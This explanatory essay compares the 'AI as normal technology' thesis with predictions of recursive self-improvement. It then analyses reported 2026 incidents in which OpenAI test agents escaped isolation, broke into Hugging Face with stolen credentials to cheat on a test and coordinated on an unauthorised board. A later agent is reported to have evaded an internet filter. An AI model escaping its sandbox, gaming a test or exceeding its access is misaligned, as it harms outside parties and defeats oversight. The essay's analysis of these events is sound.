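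The institutions may have changed as well. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, agrees that American democracy has managed dangerous technologies before, from railways to nuclear energy. But in *Slippery slop* she argues that campaign money, judges hostile to economic regulation and a president who does not enforce the law against wealthy interests now stand in the way. Her argument is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026, that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or eventually resort to harsher, less effective measures. On that account, they recommend and hope for adaptation but have not shown that it will happen.

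### If AI improves itself

The blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group in California, think the whole comparison with earlier technologies will fail. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they predict that within two to ten years AI will enter recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They expect this to make Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do "moot".

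Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles lie outside the AI system. Drug trials and company reorganisations take time, and even a highly capable model can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which obstacles a very capable system could get around. Greater intelligence can't shorten a five-year study of a drug's long-term effects to a week. But an organisation that is slow because its staff need retraining might move faster if AI did their jobs, and a new company without those staff might replace it. Historical rates of diffusion don't settle this, since people carried out all the earlier reorganisations.

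If Alexander is right, Narayanan and Kapoor have made a version of the first mistake by overlooking that AI, unlike electricity or the internet, can do the work of inventing a better version of itself. Narayanan concedes with his "unless and until" that this ability would matter. In August 2026 he and Kapoor published early evidence that AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, but it came from only two case studies and is weak evidence about agents a few years later.

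In turn, they suspect that people who expect a sudden transformation are technological determinists. They point out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, predicted AI's technical progress remarkably well in 2021 but predicted its social effects poorly, as he has acknowledged. This is good evidence against predicting a society's future from AI capabilities alone.

However, this doesn't make the AI Futures writers full determinists. Their best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, has alternative endings that depend on whether people slow AI development down. Someone can believe that a machine would have enormous effects if it were built without believing that somebody must build it. The many people who believed that nuclear weapons could end civilisation were not inconsistent when they campaigned to limit them.

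In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth. But according to a machine-written abstract of the statement, listed under Kapoor (2025), they agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also wanted independent audits, and they wanted governments to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. They would have no reason to ask for these measures if they thought the technology developed by its own logic.

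The 2026 post *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the thesis that AI is a normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it's no reason to think the thesis is false.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), the company had reduced the models' guardrails because they were supposed to be in an isolated environment. The agents got onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, where, OpenAI said, they looked for information that would help them cheat on the test. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more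 than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

No title in Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays up to August 2026 mentions the break-in, but several of the facts fit their argument. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and worked with OpenAI to contain it. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model in its defence, because guardrails kept the commercial American models from analysing the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restrictions on models could leave defenders worse off in this way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly told the Hindustan Times, in *'Primarily a PR story'*, that the ability to find security flaws can protect systems as well as break into them.

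The cause also looks fairly ordinary on some accounts. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says later reporting showed that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to talk of "AI civilizations" but thought the case showed that developers must greatly improve how they isolate and test their models. Companies already know a good deal about isolating dangerous software, so this is the kind of problem Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to solve.

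The break-in is harder to reconcile with the guide's statement that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". OpenAI was still testing one of the two models and had not released it, but the attack hit a different company. The attack did not require any customer to adopt anything, so slow diffusion gave nobody time to prepare.

They might answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents once they could reach real targets on the internet. That would save the statement but could weaken their argument, which depends on a long interval between development and deployment. If a model can be deployed by accident during a test, that interval may be very short.

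Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that organisations would notice a dangerously literal-minded system early. They gave the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and might try to steal them, which they said would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI's agents did something similar when they used stolen credentials in pursuit of what the company called a narrow testing goal. This happened in a test, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected such a system to fail, but they had assumed that the failure would harm nobody outside the test. Monitoring was also slower than the essay's discussion of real-time oversight suggests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and did not learn until the following week that the agents were OpenAI's.

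People disagree about whether to blame the agents at all. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told WVPE that switching off safeguards is a human decision. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues add that talk of "rogue" agents may hide the choices of OpenAI's managers from investigators (*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, 2026). By November, those investigators included a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

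They are right about responsibility, but managers' decisions cannot explain the whole event. If OpenAI had removed the safeguards from a 2022 model and left the same gap in its test environment, no break-in would have followed, because that model could not have found and exploited the flaw. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told WVPE that the attack showed more autonomy than anyone had yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. An investigator who holds the managers responsible must also count the models' abilities among the causes, because the managers' mistake was to give too little protection against those abilities.

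The pauses that followed also support both sides. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. This is close to the shutdown and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, and it shows that a developer can stop if it wants to. But on 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, counts this as OpenAI's second pause since July.

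Optimists can point out that the September agent seems to have done far less damage than the July ones and that OpenAI reacted within days, while critics can reply that the new safeguards failed within a month of the large training run's restart. The normal-technology thesis depends on the company learning faster than its models improve, and two incidents are too few to show whether it is.

Public institutions moved more slowly. In July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. At the end of September, President Trump met AI executives at the White House and promised "tremendous self-regulation". By then OpenAI had said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company would decide when they were good enough.
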